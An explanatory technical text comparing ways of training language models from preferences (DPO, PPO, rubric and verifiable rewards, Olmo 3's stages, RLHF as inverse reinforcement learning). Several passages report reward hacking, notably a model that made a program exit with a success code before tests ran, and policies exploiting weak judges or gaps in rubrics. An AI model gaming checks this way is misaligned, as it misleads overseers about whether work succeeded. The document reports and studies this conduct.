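DPO's loss contains only the probabilities that two language models assign to responses already in the dataset. Training is therefore ordinary supervised learning, without a reward network, a value function or text generation. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) lists lower memory use as a clear advantage of DPO.

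The reward is now β × log(π / π_ref), which Rafailov and colleagues call the *implicit reward*. A response has a high implicit reward if training has made it much more likely than under the reference policy. At the start of training the two policies are identical, so every implicit reward is 0 and the loss for each pair is 0.693. Each update makes the better response more likely and the worse one less likely. As with an ordinary reward model, the update is strongest for pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order. The researchers found that training without this weighting could ruin the model's output.

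In principle, a policy's implicit reward can express the same preferences as a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, any reward matches the implicit reward of some policy, apart from a constant for each prompt that doesn't affect how responses to that prompt compare.

"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model Is Secretly a Reward Model" tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. In one task, the policy had to write positive film reviews, and a classifier's score was the true reward. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL divergence from the reference model, even when PPO trained on the classifier itself. Both methods optimize the same objective, so PPO must have fallen short of the best solution.

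On Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of direct comparisons. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, the win rates against human summaries fell to 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO. For dialogue, the researchers couldn't get an available PPO model to do better than the base model, so they used best-of-128 sampling as a stand-in for PPO. DPO did about as well as that stand-in.

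### DPO against PPO

The DPO loss is calculated only on the responses in the dataset, so it controls the rest of the policy's behaviour loosely. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) give an extreme example. The reference policy gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never gives C. The dataset contains one comparison, in which A beats B. The DPO loss reaches its minimum once B has a probability of 0, however the policy divides the remaining probability between A and C. A policy that gives C 90% of the time and A 10% therefore minimises the loss, although nobody has judged C. PPO can't produce this policy, because the KL penalty for giving C would be infinite.

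A real language model gives every response some probability, so the penalty is never infinite. But a milder version of the problem appeared in a simulation with eight possible responses, where DPO more than doubled the probability of one response missing from the data, from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated missing responses, but PPO kept their probability low because it generates responses during training and the KL penalty applies to those responses.

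Xu and colleagues proved that every policy PPO can reach also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO can't reach every policy that does so. Their proof assumes that the reward model has fitted the comparisons as closely as possible. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) shows that if a condition implicit in DPO's derivation fails, the policy that RLHF aims for doesn't minimise the DPO loss.

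The language models in Xu and colleagues' experiments mostly did better with PPO than with DPO. On prompts from HH-RLHF, GPT-4 preferred PPO's response 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with 28% ties. The gap was much larger on a set of competitive programming problems. After supervised fine-tuning, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of them. PPO, with test results as the reward, raised this to 22.4%. Training with DPO on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset reduced it to 0%, and the model wrote meaningless code fragments.

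DPO's results also depended on where the responses came from. On a safety dataset, a policy fine-tuned on general instructions had a safety rate of only 55.4% after DPO. Fine-tuning it first on safe responses from the same dataset raised the rate to 71.8%. The researchers then tried *iterative* DPO, in which the latest policy writes new responses, a reward model labels them, and DPO trains on the new pairs. This raised safety to 99.9%, slightly above PPO's 99.5%, but the responses were much less helpful than PPO's. Iterative DPO also needs the separate reward model that DPO was supposed to remove.

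PPO needs careful tuning to show these advantages. With small batches, it cut the share of introductory programming problems a model could solve from 38.6% to 18.0%. Larger batches and two other changes raised the share to 44.4%. Some of the disagreement between the 2023 and 2024 results may therefore come from how much effort each team put into tuning PPO.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods in a more controlled way, using each to train a 13-billion-parameter model on the same preference data. PPO scored higher on all five datasets, but by an average of only 0.7 points across 11 benchmarks. It was 2.9 points better at coding and 2.5 points worse at truthfulness. The choice of dataset mattered far more. DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets, compared with 56.8 for the model before any preference training.

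A better reward model didn't help PPO much. A 70-billion-parameter reward model improved best-of-n sampling by 10.3 points, compared with 5.8 for a 13-billion-parameter one. But policies trained with PPO averaged 62.8 with the larger reward model and 62.2 with the smaller one. The gain was mainly in school-level maths, which rose from 53% to 58%.

### Why a separate reward model can still help

It is odd that PPO beats DPO at all, because a reward model learns about people's preferences only from the comparisons, and so can't give the policy any information about them that DPO lacks. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two methods end with the same policy if the reward model can represent the same rewards as the policy's implicit reward and both methods find their exact optimum.

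The researchers then tested this on Reddit summaries. Ordinary DPO trained on the human comparisons. In the *online* version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the same comparisons ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and the worst. Both versions used the same algorithm, settings and number of updates. The online policy's summaries did clearly better with GPT-4o as the judge. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained with ordinary DPO, without new human data.

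Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for why online training helps, and the one left standing was that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. They compare this to a maze, where judging a path only requires seeing whether it reaches the goal without going through a wall, but walking it requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. They ruled out a benefit from more examples because nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the result. They also ruled out the reward model making better use of varied data, because online training still helped when all the comparisons came from a single policy.

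If the rule for judging is simple, a network can learn it from relatively few comparisons. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are best under some simple rule, whereas DPO searches all policies. Two results support this. Separate reward models predicted held-out comparisons better than implicit rewards did, even though both started from the same network and used the same data. A reward model much smaller than the policy also picked summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, which would be surprising if judging were as hard as writing. OpenAI's use of a 6-billion-parameter reward model for the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT is also consistent with this.

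The experiments cover one task. For some tasks, judging an output may be no easier than producing one, and the theory predicts that DPO would lose little on those tasks.

### AI judges and written principles

In 2022, Anthropic replaced some of its human judges with a language model. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues wrote a short list of principles for harmless behaviour. A language model first used these principles to criticise and rewrite its own harmful responses, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the rewritten versions. A model then compared pairs of responses, with one of the principles in its prompt, and the researchers used its choices to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. People still compared responses for helpfulness.

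Training therefore still used a reward network, and people kept some control. But they now expressed their views on harm in a page of text instead of tens of thousands of separate choices. The text is easier to read and change, though the result then depends on how the model interprets it.

AI judgements can be good training data. The best dataset in Ivison and colleagues' comparison was UltraFeedback, in which a language model had scored each response on several qualities. A model trained with DPO on about 61,000 of its comparisons scored 61.0, while one trained on more than 158,000 human comparisons from HH-RLHF scored 58.1. Human judgement alone doesn't explain the weaker result, because HelpSteer, in which people scored separate qualities, reached 58.0 with only 9,270 comparisons. Asking about each quality separately may have mattered as much as whether a person or a model answered. Comparisons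 by volunteers on the website Chatbot Arena produced the worst model, mainly because its safety score fell from 91.8 to 58.1.

The wording of an AI judge's instructions can change its verdict. Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare DPO's summaries with PPO's. When they asked which summary covered the important points better, GPT-4 chose the DPO summary 47% of the time. When they also asked which was more concise, it chose the DPO summary 54% of the time, closer to the 58% for human judges. With the simpler question, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

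### Judges that explain their scores

An ordinary reward model reads a response and outputs a number, with no chance to check a calculation first. A *generative reward model* is a language model that writes an assessment before it gives a score. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one example, DeepSeek-GRM, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It writes principles that suit the prompt, criticises the responses against them and then scores each response. The assessments vary from run to run, so developers can generate several and add up the scores. The researchers found that this improved accuracy, so developers can get better rewards by generating more assessments instead of using a larger model.

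Such a judge can itself be trained with reinforcement learning. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains two models in turn. One reads the prompt and writes a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good response. The other reads the rubric and two responses, explains its reasoning and picks the better response. Their reward is 1 if the choice matches the preference recorded in the dataset and 0 otherwise. Training therefore still relies on recorded preferences, but the reward model has to give reasons that people can read before it chooses.

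*Open Rubric System* (2026) replaces the learned scoring function with a judge that compares responses two at a time. The judge uses criteria adapted to each pair under a general written rubric, and the system adds up the results outside the model.

Rubric scores can also serve directly as rewards. Suppose a user asks about chest pain, and a doctor has written a rubric worth 10 points: 5 for telling the user when to call an ambulance, 3 for asking how long the pain has lasted and 2 for naming common harmless causes. A judge checks each criterion separately, and a response that meets only the first and last criteria gets 7 points. These checks are narrower than asking which response is better, so a judge should find them easier to answer reliably, and a developer can see which criteria earned the points.

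This has made rubrics popular for reinforcement learning on tasks with no single correct answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a study in which automatic checks for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open questions worked better together than either did alone.

But a rubric only rewards what is on it, so a response to the chest-pain question could earn all 10 points and still recommend a dangerous drug. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways in which a policy can exploit this kind of reward. A weak judge may give credit for criteria that the response doesn't meet. The rubric may also omit something important, so that even a judge that applies it perfectly can give a bad response a high score.

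In their experiments, stronger judges reduced the first problem but not the second. Judges with a rubric preferred the trained policy's responses, while judges without one preferred the original model's. Training had improved the responses mostly on criteria about completeness and the presence of certain content, but had made them less accurate, less relevant and less concise. Length bias is similar, since adding material is an easy way to meet more criteria.

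Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that is computed from the policy's own log-probabilities and needs no stronger judge. It showed when a policy trained with a weak judge had stopped improving.

### Automatic checks

A *verifiable reward* comes from a program. For a maths problem, the program compares the final answer with a known one, and for code it runs unit tests. The result is usually 1 or 0, and there is no network whose mistakes a policy could exploit. However, the method depends on a verifiable ground truth (*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, 2026). Besides maths and programming, researchers have applied it to reading text in images and counting objects.

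The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Guo, Yang and colleagues (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025) first trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning. It received one reward for correct answers and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to more than 70%.

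The researchers said they avoided a neural reward model here because the policy might learn to exploit it in such a long training run. They added that retraining the reward model to prevent this would have taken more computing power and complicated the process.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, faults that a check of the final answer can't detect. For R1 itself, DeepSeek therefore added supervised fine-tuning and a reward for keeping to one language. It also used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety in the last stage of training, because no program can check either. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, while the safety model scored the reasoning too. DeepSeek limited these rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 training steps after finding that longer use could lead the model to exploit them.

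DeepSeek also dropped PPO's value function. Its algorithm, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), generates a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. If 2 of 8 answers to a maths problem are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct answers get an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. If all 8 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

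The original version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives extra weight to very hard and very easy problems. If 1 answer in 8 is correct, its advantage grows from 0.875 to 2.65. If 4 in 8 are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1. Several later systems leave this step out.

An automatic check can verify only what its designers thought to test. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic describe a model that learned to make a program exit with a success code before the tests could run, which the checker counted as a pass. The reward accurately reflected the exit code, which no longer showed whether the program worked.

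The checks may also contain mistakes. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) had language models write both the solutions and the test cases for many of their programming problems. They kept problems whose solution passed more than 80% of the tests, and deleted the tests it failed. This removes tests that contradict the solution, but doesn't catch errors that appear in both.

A rise in test scores also does not prove that the reward caused it. Ettinger and colleagues cite studies in which meaningless rewards worked as well as true ones because the model had already seen the test problems during its earlier training. In such cases, reinforcement learning may only bring out answers the model has memorized.

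### What each stage added to Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, released the finished Olmo 3 models along with their data, code and intermediate versions, so researchers can follow one model through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The Think version reasons before it answers.

The researchers used about 2.3 million examples for SFT. Other models, mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote most of the reasoning and answers. The researchers used automatic checks to discard incorrect answers where they could, so these checks influenced the model even before reinforcement learning began.

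DPO then used 200,000 pairs of responses, each with one from Qwen 3 32B and one from the much weaker Qwen 3 0.6B. The researchers always labelled the stronger model's response as better, without a person or AI judge comparing the two. D-REX similarly ranked game recordings by how they were made, using the amount of noise in the policy that produced them.

Fine-tuning Olmo on more reasoning from Qwen 3 32B, the stronger model, made it worse, so Qwen's responses were no longer useful as demonstrations. Training Olmo on the contrast between those responses and bad ones still improved it. A comparison can apparently teach a model something even when imitating the better response can't, as T-REX's results had suggested for games.

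The last stage used about 105,000 prompts with four kinds of reward. A program compared maths answers with known ones, unit tests checked code, and small functions checked whether a response obeyed instructions such as a word limit. About a fifth of the prompts were chat. For these, Qwen 3 32B gave each response a score between 0 and 1, sometimes comparing it with a reference answer.

The table shows scores for the 32-billion-parameter model. Olmo 3.1 is the same model after more reinforcement learning, 2,300 steps instead of 750.

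| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | Olmo 3 | Olmo 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
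| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

DPO helped most with chat, programming and maths, but slightly weakened the model's ability to follow precise instructions. Reinforcement learning more than made up for this, raising the IFBench score from 34.4 to 68.1, as you would expect from a reward that checks instructions directly. Knowledge hardly changed at any stage. Safety improved a great deal during the extra training, although it wasn't one of the four categories of prompts.

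The chat score, by contrast, fell. AlpacaEval has a language model compare responses with those of another system, and DPO had raised Olmo's score by 9.5 points. Reinforcement learning erased that whole gain, even though a fifth of the prompts had a chat reward. The drop is far larger than the variation of about 1.2 points that the researchers measured between runs. Evidently, either the reward from one AI judge didn't preserve what another AI judge preferred, or the other rewards outweighed it. The 7-billion-parameter model's score kept rising, from 43.9 after the first stage to 50.6 after the second and 52.1 after the third.

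These results don't isolate the effects of the algorithms, because each stage also used new data. But Ettinger and colleagues found that reinforcement learning achieved more after DPO than directly after SFT, so the stages seem to build on each other.

Olmo's developers also removed the KL penalty from the reinforcement learning stage and saw no overoptimisation or instability. Ziegler and colleagues' policy had collapsed into gibberish without the penalty. Most of Olmo's rewards came from programs, which don't give high scores to gibberish, so there was less need to keep the policy close to the reference policy. The evidence is weaker for the chat prompts, because a language model scored those responses.

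An outside test suggests that some behaviour comes mostly from SFT. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) studied how language models choose between risky options and found large differences between Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without visible reasoning. The differences were already there after SFT, and neither DPO nor reinforcement learning changed these choices systematically.

The developers of Olmo 3 Instruct also mixed sources of preference. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), its DPO stage used about 260,000 pairs, including multi-turn conversations and pairs that a GPT model had judged. Ettinger and colleagues also adjusted response lengths in the pairs to encourage short answers, addressing length bias in the data instead of correcting the reward.

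The stages have no fixed order. Apertus 1.5, another model with open training data, went through reinforcement learning, then DPO, then a final alignment stage, according to the list of its published versions in *Represented but misread* (2026).

### Rewards for chat in commercial systems

Commercial laboratories describe their chat rewards in much less detail. In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's new constitution*, which announced a constitution, a long document on the character and values it wants its model Claude to have. Anthropic reports that Claude uses the constitution to produce training data, including conversations, responses that fit its values and rankings of possible responses. According to the constitution, Anthropic also uses several kinds of reinforcement learning, partly to improve performance on tasks and partly to reinforce the intended character.

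Rankings by a model that follows written principles are clearly related to the 2022 method. But Anthropic doesn't reveal whether these rankings train a separate reward model, how many human comparisons it still collects, or how it weights each reward. OpenAI also didn't publish how it weighted its reward signals when it explained the 2025 GPT-4o update.

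## Whether chat training is inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) originally inferred a reward from demonstrations, whereas InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings. Sun and van der Schaar nevertheless count reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a kind of IRL. They argue that writing text is a decision process with known rules but no given reward, and that RLHF infers the missing reward from human data. Most of this is true, but RLHF is a kind of IRL only if ranking somebody else's answers counts as behaviour.

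### Known dynamics and a missing reward

The *dynamics* of a decision process are the rules that turn a state and an action into the next state. In an Atari game the learner has to discover them by playing. With text they are trivial, because the next state is the old text with one more token. A developer can therefore run a language model's policy as often as necessary without a simulator. Sun and van der Schaar consider access to the dynamics essential, because it lets a learner train on the states that its own actions lead to, which plain behavioural cloning doesn't do.

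This is only true within a single response. In a conversation, the next state also includes the user's reply, and for a model that operates websites, it includes whatever the site sends back. Ouyang and colleagues avoided this problem when training InstructGPT by treating each prompt as a separate one-step task, known as a *bandit* problem, in which the policy gets a prompt, writes a response and receives one score. Only the KL penalty still applied token by token.

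Automatic checks can also supply the reward directly for maths and programming. Sun and van der Schaar themselves describe training on such checks as a departure from RLHF that needs no neural reward model. Olmo 3's last training stage combined automatic checks with scores from an AI judge, so part of it was ordinary reinforcement learning with a given reward. The claim that chat training is IRL can therefore apply only to the learned part of a chatbot's reward.

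### Judgements instead of behaviour

In the usual form of IRL, the expert and the learner do the same task, such as driving the kart. InstructGPT's labellers wrote demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but for the reward model they ranked responses that language models had written. A policy that reproduced their ranking would be good at judging responses rather than writing them.

The demonstrations did affect the reward in one small way, because Ouyang and colleagues shifted all the scores by a constant before reinforcement learning so that the labellers' own answers averaged 0. But adding a constant doesn't change which responses the reward favours.

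The labellers also had to work out what the customer who wrote a prompt had wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the labellers could misread this. When a Pittsburgh taxi driver avoids a road, the choice is some evidence of what that driver values, but a labeller's ranking shows what the labeller, following OpenAI's instructions, thinks a stranger would value.

IRL and chat training also differ in what makes a reward correct. In the same paper, Sun and van der Schaar define IRL more narrowly, as learning a reward from recorded behaviour such that maximising the reward would produce the same behaviour. To check this, an IRL algorithm has to repeatedly work out which policy the current reward leads to. A Bradley–Terry reward model only has to predict the labellers' comparisons, so developers can fit it without running a policy. Chat training is meant to produce better responses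 than the ones the labellers ranked, so it would have failed if maximising the reward model's score only reproduced those responses.

A table of problem settings in the same paper uses this narrower definition. It classifies RLHF, direct preference optimization (DPO) and T-REX as "preference-based RL", separate from IRL, and lists their data as preferences rather than behaviour.

The argument for calling chat training inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is that a labeller who picks A over B has made a choice, and a reward can explain that choice just as it can explain a route. Jeon and colleagues' formula treats both in the same way, and maximum-entropy IRL reduces to the Bradley–Terry model when there are only two options. Brown and colleagues set a precedent by putting "Inverse Reinforcement Learning" in the title of their T-REX paper, although T-REX is a mixed case because the items it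 ranked were demonstrations.

| Method | Data for the reward | Who produced the behaviour | When the reward was fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-entropy IRL | Demonstrations | The demonstrators | In alternation with finding the policy |
| T-REX | A ranking of demonstrations | Partly trained policies or novice players | Once, before reinforcement learning |
| Christiano and colleagues' system | Comparisons of short clips | The policy in training | Throughout reinforcement learning |
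| InstructGPT | Rankings of responses | Mostly SFT models, with some PPO policies | Before reinforcement learning, with the option of further rounds |

Sun and van der Schaar use the term "inverse reinforcement learning" (IRL) broadly enough to include Prompt-OIRL, a 2023 system that chooses how to word a prompt for a maths question. Its reward model learns from records of whether each wording led a language model to the correct answer. These records contain no demonstrations or preferences, so "IRL" here means little more than learning to predict a score. Swamy and colleagues, by contrast, use "inverse RL" for learning a reward from demonstrations.

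The choice of name matters because the methods have different strengths and limits. An IRL algorithm that matches the demonstrator's feature totals is guaranteed to do as well as the demonstrator, and normally does no better. RLHF has no such guarantee or limit, and its results depend on how well people judge rather than how well they perform. "Preference-based reinforcement learning" is therefore the more informative name. Calling RLHF a form of IRL isn't wrong, since it infers a reward from human choices, but the name could wrongly suggest that the chatbot's reward came from watching experts.

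### The line of descent to ChatGPT

Two methods can share their mathematics without one having led to the other. Ouyang and colleagues trace RLHF to Christiano and colleagues' work on simulated robots and Atari games and to Ibarz and colleagues' Atari experiments. They follow the procedure that Ziegler, Stiennon and their colleagues later used in experiments on language models. They also mention earlier uses of human feedback as a reward in dialogue, translation and story generation.

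Many of the same people worked on these projects. Paul Christiano co-wrote the 2017 paper on comparing clips, the 2019 and 2020 papers on training language models, and the InstructGPT paper. Jan Leike co-wrote the 2017 paper, the 2018 Atari paper and the InstructGPT paper. OpenAI later said that it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT.

The InstructGPT paper doesn't cite T-REX, Ng and Russell's paper on inverse reinforcement learning, or Ziebart and colleagues' maximum-entropy method, but that doesn't prove OpenAI's researchers ignored this work. T-REX resembles InstructGPT more than Christiano and colleagues' system does, because T-REX and InstructGPT both split rankings into pairs and finish training the reward model before running PPO. But T-REX also builds on Christiano and colleagues' way of learning from comparisons, which explains much of the resemblance. T-REX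 is therefore best seen as a parallel development rather than a step toward ChatGPT.

In the research that led to ChatGPT, demonstrations mainly gave the policy a good starting point. But in some of their Atari runs, Ibarz and colleagues also used demonstrations to train the reward model. Researchers have since tried similar ideas on text.

### Rewards from written answers alone

In 2024, Sun and van der Schaar proposed *Alignment from Demonstrations*, which learns a reward for a language model from example answers, without comparisons. It relies on the fact that the KL divergence between two policies depends on the direction you measure it in. SFT minimises the *forward* divergence, which is an average over the demonstrator's responses and mainly penalises a model for missing responses the demonstrator would write. The *reverse* divergence is an average over the model's own responses and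 mainly penalises it for writing responses the demonstrator wouldn't.

Suppose a demonstrator gives answers A and B 49.5% of the time each and a bad answer, C, 1% of the time. One policy gives A 98% of the time and B and C 1% each. Another gives A and B 35% each and C 30%. The forward divergence is 1.59 for the first policy and 0.31 for the second, so SFT would favour the second, even though it gives many more bad answers. The reverse divergence is 0.63 for the first and 0.78 for the second, so it favours the first, even though that policy rarely gives B. If a policy could copy the demonstrator exactly, both divergences would be 0 and the choice between them wouldn't matter.

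To calculate the reverse divergence, you would need the demonstrator's probability of writing each of the model's responses, which nobody knows. The method therefore trains a second network, a *discriminator*, to tell the demonstrator's responses from the model's. If D(y) is the probability it gives that response y came from the demonstrator, the reward is:

r(y) = log D(y) − log(1 − D(y))

If the demonstrator writes a certain response 30% of the time and the model writes it 10% of the time, a perfect discriminator given equal numbers of responses from both outputs D = 0.75. The reward is then log 3, or 1.10, so the model learns to write this response more often. Once the model also writes it 30% of the time, D is 0.5 and the reward is 0.

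This method is much closer to classical IRL than RLHF is, and it shares classical IRL's limitation that the reward depends on who probably wrote a response rather than on how good it is. An excellent answer that the demonstrator would hardly ever write gets a negative reward if the model writes it more often than the demonstrator would.

*SPIN* (self-play fine-tuning), which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes comparisons from demonstrations without a person judging which response is better. As Swamy and colleagues describe it, the model writes its own response to each prompt, and DPO then trains the model on that response paired with the demonstration, which is always marked as better.

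SPIN may not add anything to SFT. Swamy and colleagues proved that if you replace the curved logistic function in SPIN's loss with a straight line, the average update is the same as in SFT. SPIN raises the probability of the demonstration, as SFT does, and also lowers the probability of the model's own responses, but with a straight line the second effect averages to zero. Suppose a model gives two responses with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Raising the first probability by a tiny amount δ lowers the second by δ, so the logarithm of the first rises by about δ/0.6 and the logarithm of the second falls by about δ/0.4. Weighted by how often the model writes each response, the average change is 0.6 × δ/0.6 − 0.4 × δ/0.4 = 0.

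The original SPIN uses the logistic function, so the proof doesn't show that it is equivalent to SFT. Swamy and colleagues list it, along with Alignment from Demonstrations and two other methods, among the interactive approaches that have done better than plain SFT. But the proof does mean that adding the model's own responses can't by itself explain SPIN's advantage. Some of it probably comes from the logistic function, which gives less weight to pairs that the model already distinguishes.

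*Beyond Imitation* (2025) argues that, under standard assumptions, SFT is already a form of IRL. Its method recovers a reward for every token from the demonstrations, relative to a baseline, and uses it for further reinforcement learning. Across four pretrained models and four tests of instruction following, this consistently improved on SFT and matched or beat SPIN and similar methods. *Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) also trains a language model with PPO using only demonstrations.

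These results suggest that SFT doesn't extract everything useful from a set of written answers. They don't show that demonstrations can replace comparisons, because the main baselines also learned from demonstrations. They also make "IRL" a less useful label for RLHF, because if plain SFT counts as IRL too, the label no longer distinguishes imitating answers from training against a reward model.

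### Why a detour through a reward model can help

Ng and Russell argued for IRL on the grounds that a task's reward is often simpler than the policy that achieves it, and so easier to learn. Swamy and colleagues use the same argument to explain why RLHF often does better than DPO. This explanation is the most useful result of comparing RLHF with IRL, whether or not RLHF counts as a form of IRL.

In experiments on Reddit summaries, the reward model and DPO learned from the same comparisons. Processing data can lose information about its source but can't add any (a theorem called the *data processing inequality*), so the reward model couldn't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons did. Yet online training with the reward model's rankings beat ordinary DPO.

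A learner usually practises so that it can learn to recover from its mistakes, as the kart did with DAgger. But a language model normally can't delete a token once it has written it, and here there was no expert to offer new advice. Swamy and colleagues also measured, without using a judge, how well each policy fitted the human comparisons while staying close to its reference policy. Online training still did better, so the AI judge alone doesn't explain the result.

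Xu and colleagues had attributed the gap to DPO's weak control over responses missing from the data. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes, but both of their versions used DPO with the same kind of penalty, and the gap remained. They also cite experiments in which adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO didn't fully close the gap.

Another possibility is that reward models are more accurate on unfamiliar responses. To test this, the researchers compared separate reward models with two kinds of reward calculated from a policy's token probabilities, one with a reference policy, as in DPO, and one without. The separate models predicted held-out comparisons best, and DPO's implicit rewards did worst. The three ranked in the same order when used to pick the best of n sampled responses, as n grew. But the held-out comparisons resembled the training data, so accuracy on unfamiliar responses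 can't be the whole explanation. Something must also make the separate reward easier to learn.

Swamy and colleagues think it is the difference between judging a finished response and choosing each token. Suppose an answer can begin with "Yes" or "No", and each beginning has two possible endings. The "Yes" answers have rewards of 2 and 0, and the "No" answers both have rewards of 1. If the policy maximises reward plus entropy, its probability of starting with "Yes" is:

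(exp(2) + exp(0)) / (exp(2) + exp(0) + exp(1) + exp(1)) = 8.39 / 13.83 = 0.61

Judging an answer requires only that answer's reward, but a policy can choose the first token correctly only by accounting for every ending that could follow. This is easy with four possible answers, but long responses have far too many possible endings to list. DPO's formula can turn any policy into a reward, but getting from a reward to its best policy requires reinforcement learning. DPO has to learn the policy, which is the harder of the two, directly from the comparisons.

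Swamy and colleagues tested in two ways whether online training loses its advantage when judging is as hard as writing, as their explanation predicts.

They first made writing easier by asking for two-word summaries, with a limit of 5 tokens instead of 53. GPT-4o wrote the training summaries and chose the better one in each pair. Online training then improved the win rate by at most about one percentage point. However, two-word summaries may leave little room for any method to improve.

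The researchers then made judging harder by ranking summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with one particular reference summary. A judge can do this reliably only if it knows the reference, and a model that knows the reference could write it out. Online training did not improve the score. An extra round of ordinary DPO raised it slightly, so there was still room to improve.

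Another prediction, still untested, is that with enough comparisons DPO should learn the policy just as well, closing the gap. When the researchers varied the amount of data, the gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points. They suggest that even the full dataset is far too small for DPO to catch up. That is plausible, but the result would also fit an explanation in which the gap never closes.

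### Judging without being able to write

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) disputes part of this reasoning. It also starts from the observation that DPO's implicit rewards tend to be less accurate than separate reward models. But it proves that an implicit reward can learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them, contrary to one explanation in earlier work for the lower accuracy.

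An implicit reward measures how much training changes a response's probability, not the probability itself. Suppose a model writes a correct solution once in a million attempts before training. Even if training raises this to only about 2.7 in a million, an implicit reward with β at 1 can score every correct solution at least 1 point above every wrong one. The reward then distinguishes correct solutions from wrong ones perfectly, but the model still almost never writes a correct one.

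Razin and colleagues tested this with *Hamiltonian cycles*, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but computer scientists believe that finding one is hard in general. The researchers trained a language model with 1 billion parameters on pairs of correct and incorrect routes. Used as an implicit reward model, it scored the correct route higher in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model. When asked to write routes, it produced no correct ones.

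They attribute the usual accuracy gap to implicit rewards depending too much on exact wording. A separate reward model scores the network's internal representation of a response, which is often similar for two sentences with the same meaning. An implicit reward adds up the log-probabilities of particular tokens, so raising the reward of "The meeting is cancelled" may leave the reward of "They called off the meeting" unchanged, or even lower it.

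Separate reward models judge some kinds of unfamiliar material better than implicit rewards do, but not all. In experiments with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, separate reward models were more robust when the researchers paraphrased or translated the responses. But when models trained on general chat comparisons judged maths and code, the implicit rewards did about as well or better.

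This weakens one of Swamy and colleagues' supporting arguments, because the lower accuracy of implicit rewards no longer shows that writing is harder to learn than judging. Dependence on exact wording could also explain their ROUGE-L result. ROUGE-L rewards exact word matches, so a method that relies on exact wording should lose little.

The Hamiltonian cycle experiment doesn't refute their main explanation, which is about how well the trained policy writes, because it compared two ways of judging responses, not two ways of training a policy to write them. It also shows why the difference between judging and writing matters, since a policy that had learned to classify nearly every pair correctly still couldn't do the task. To decide between the explanations, researchers could test online training on tasks where judging is easy but exact wording matters, such as writing code that has to run.
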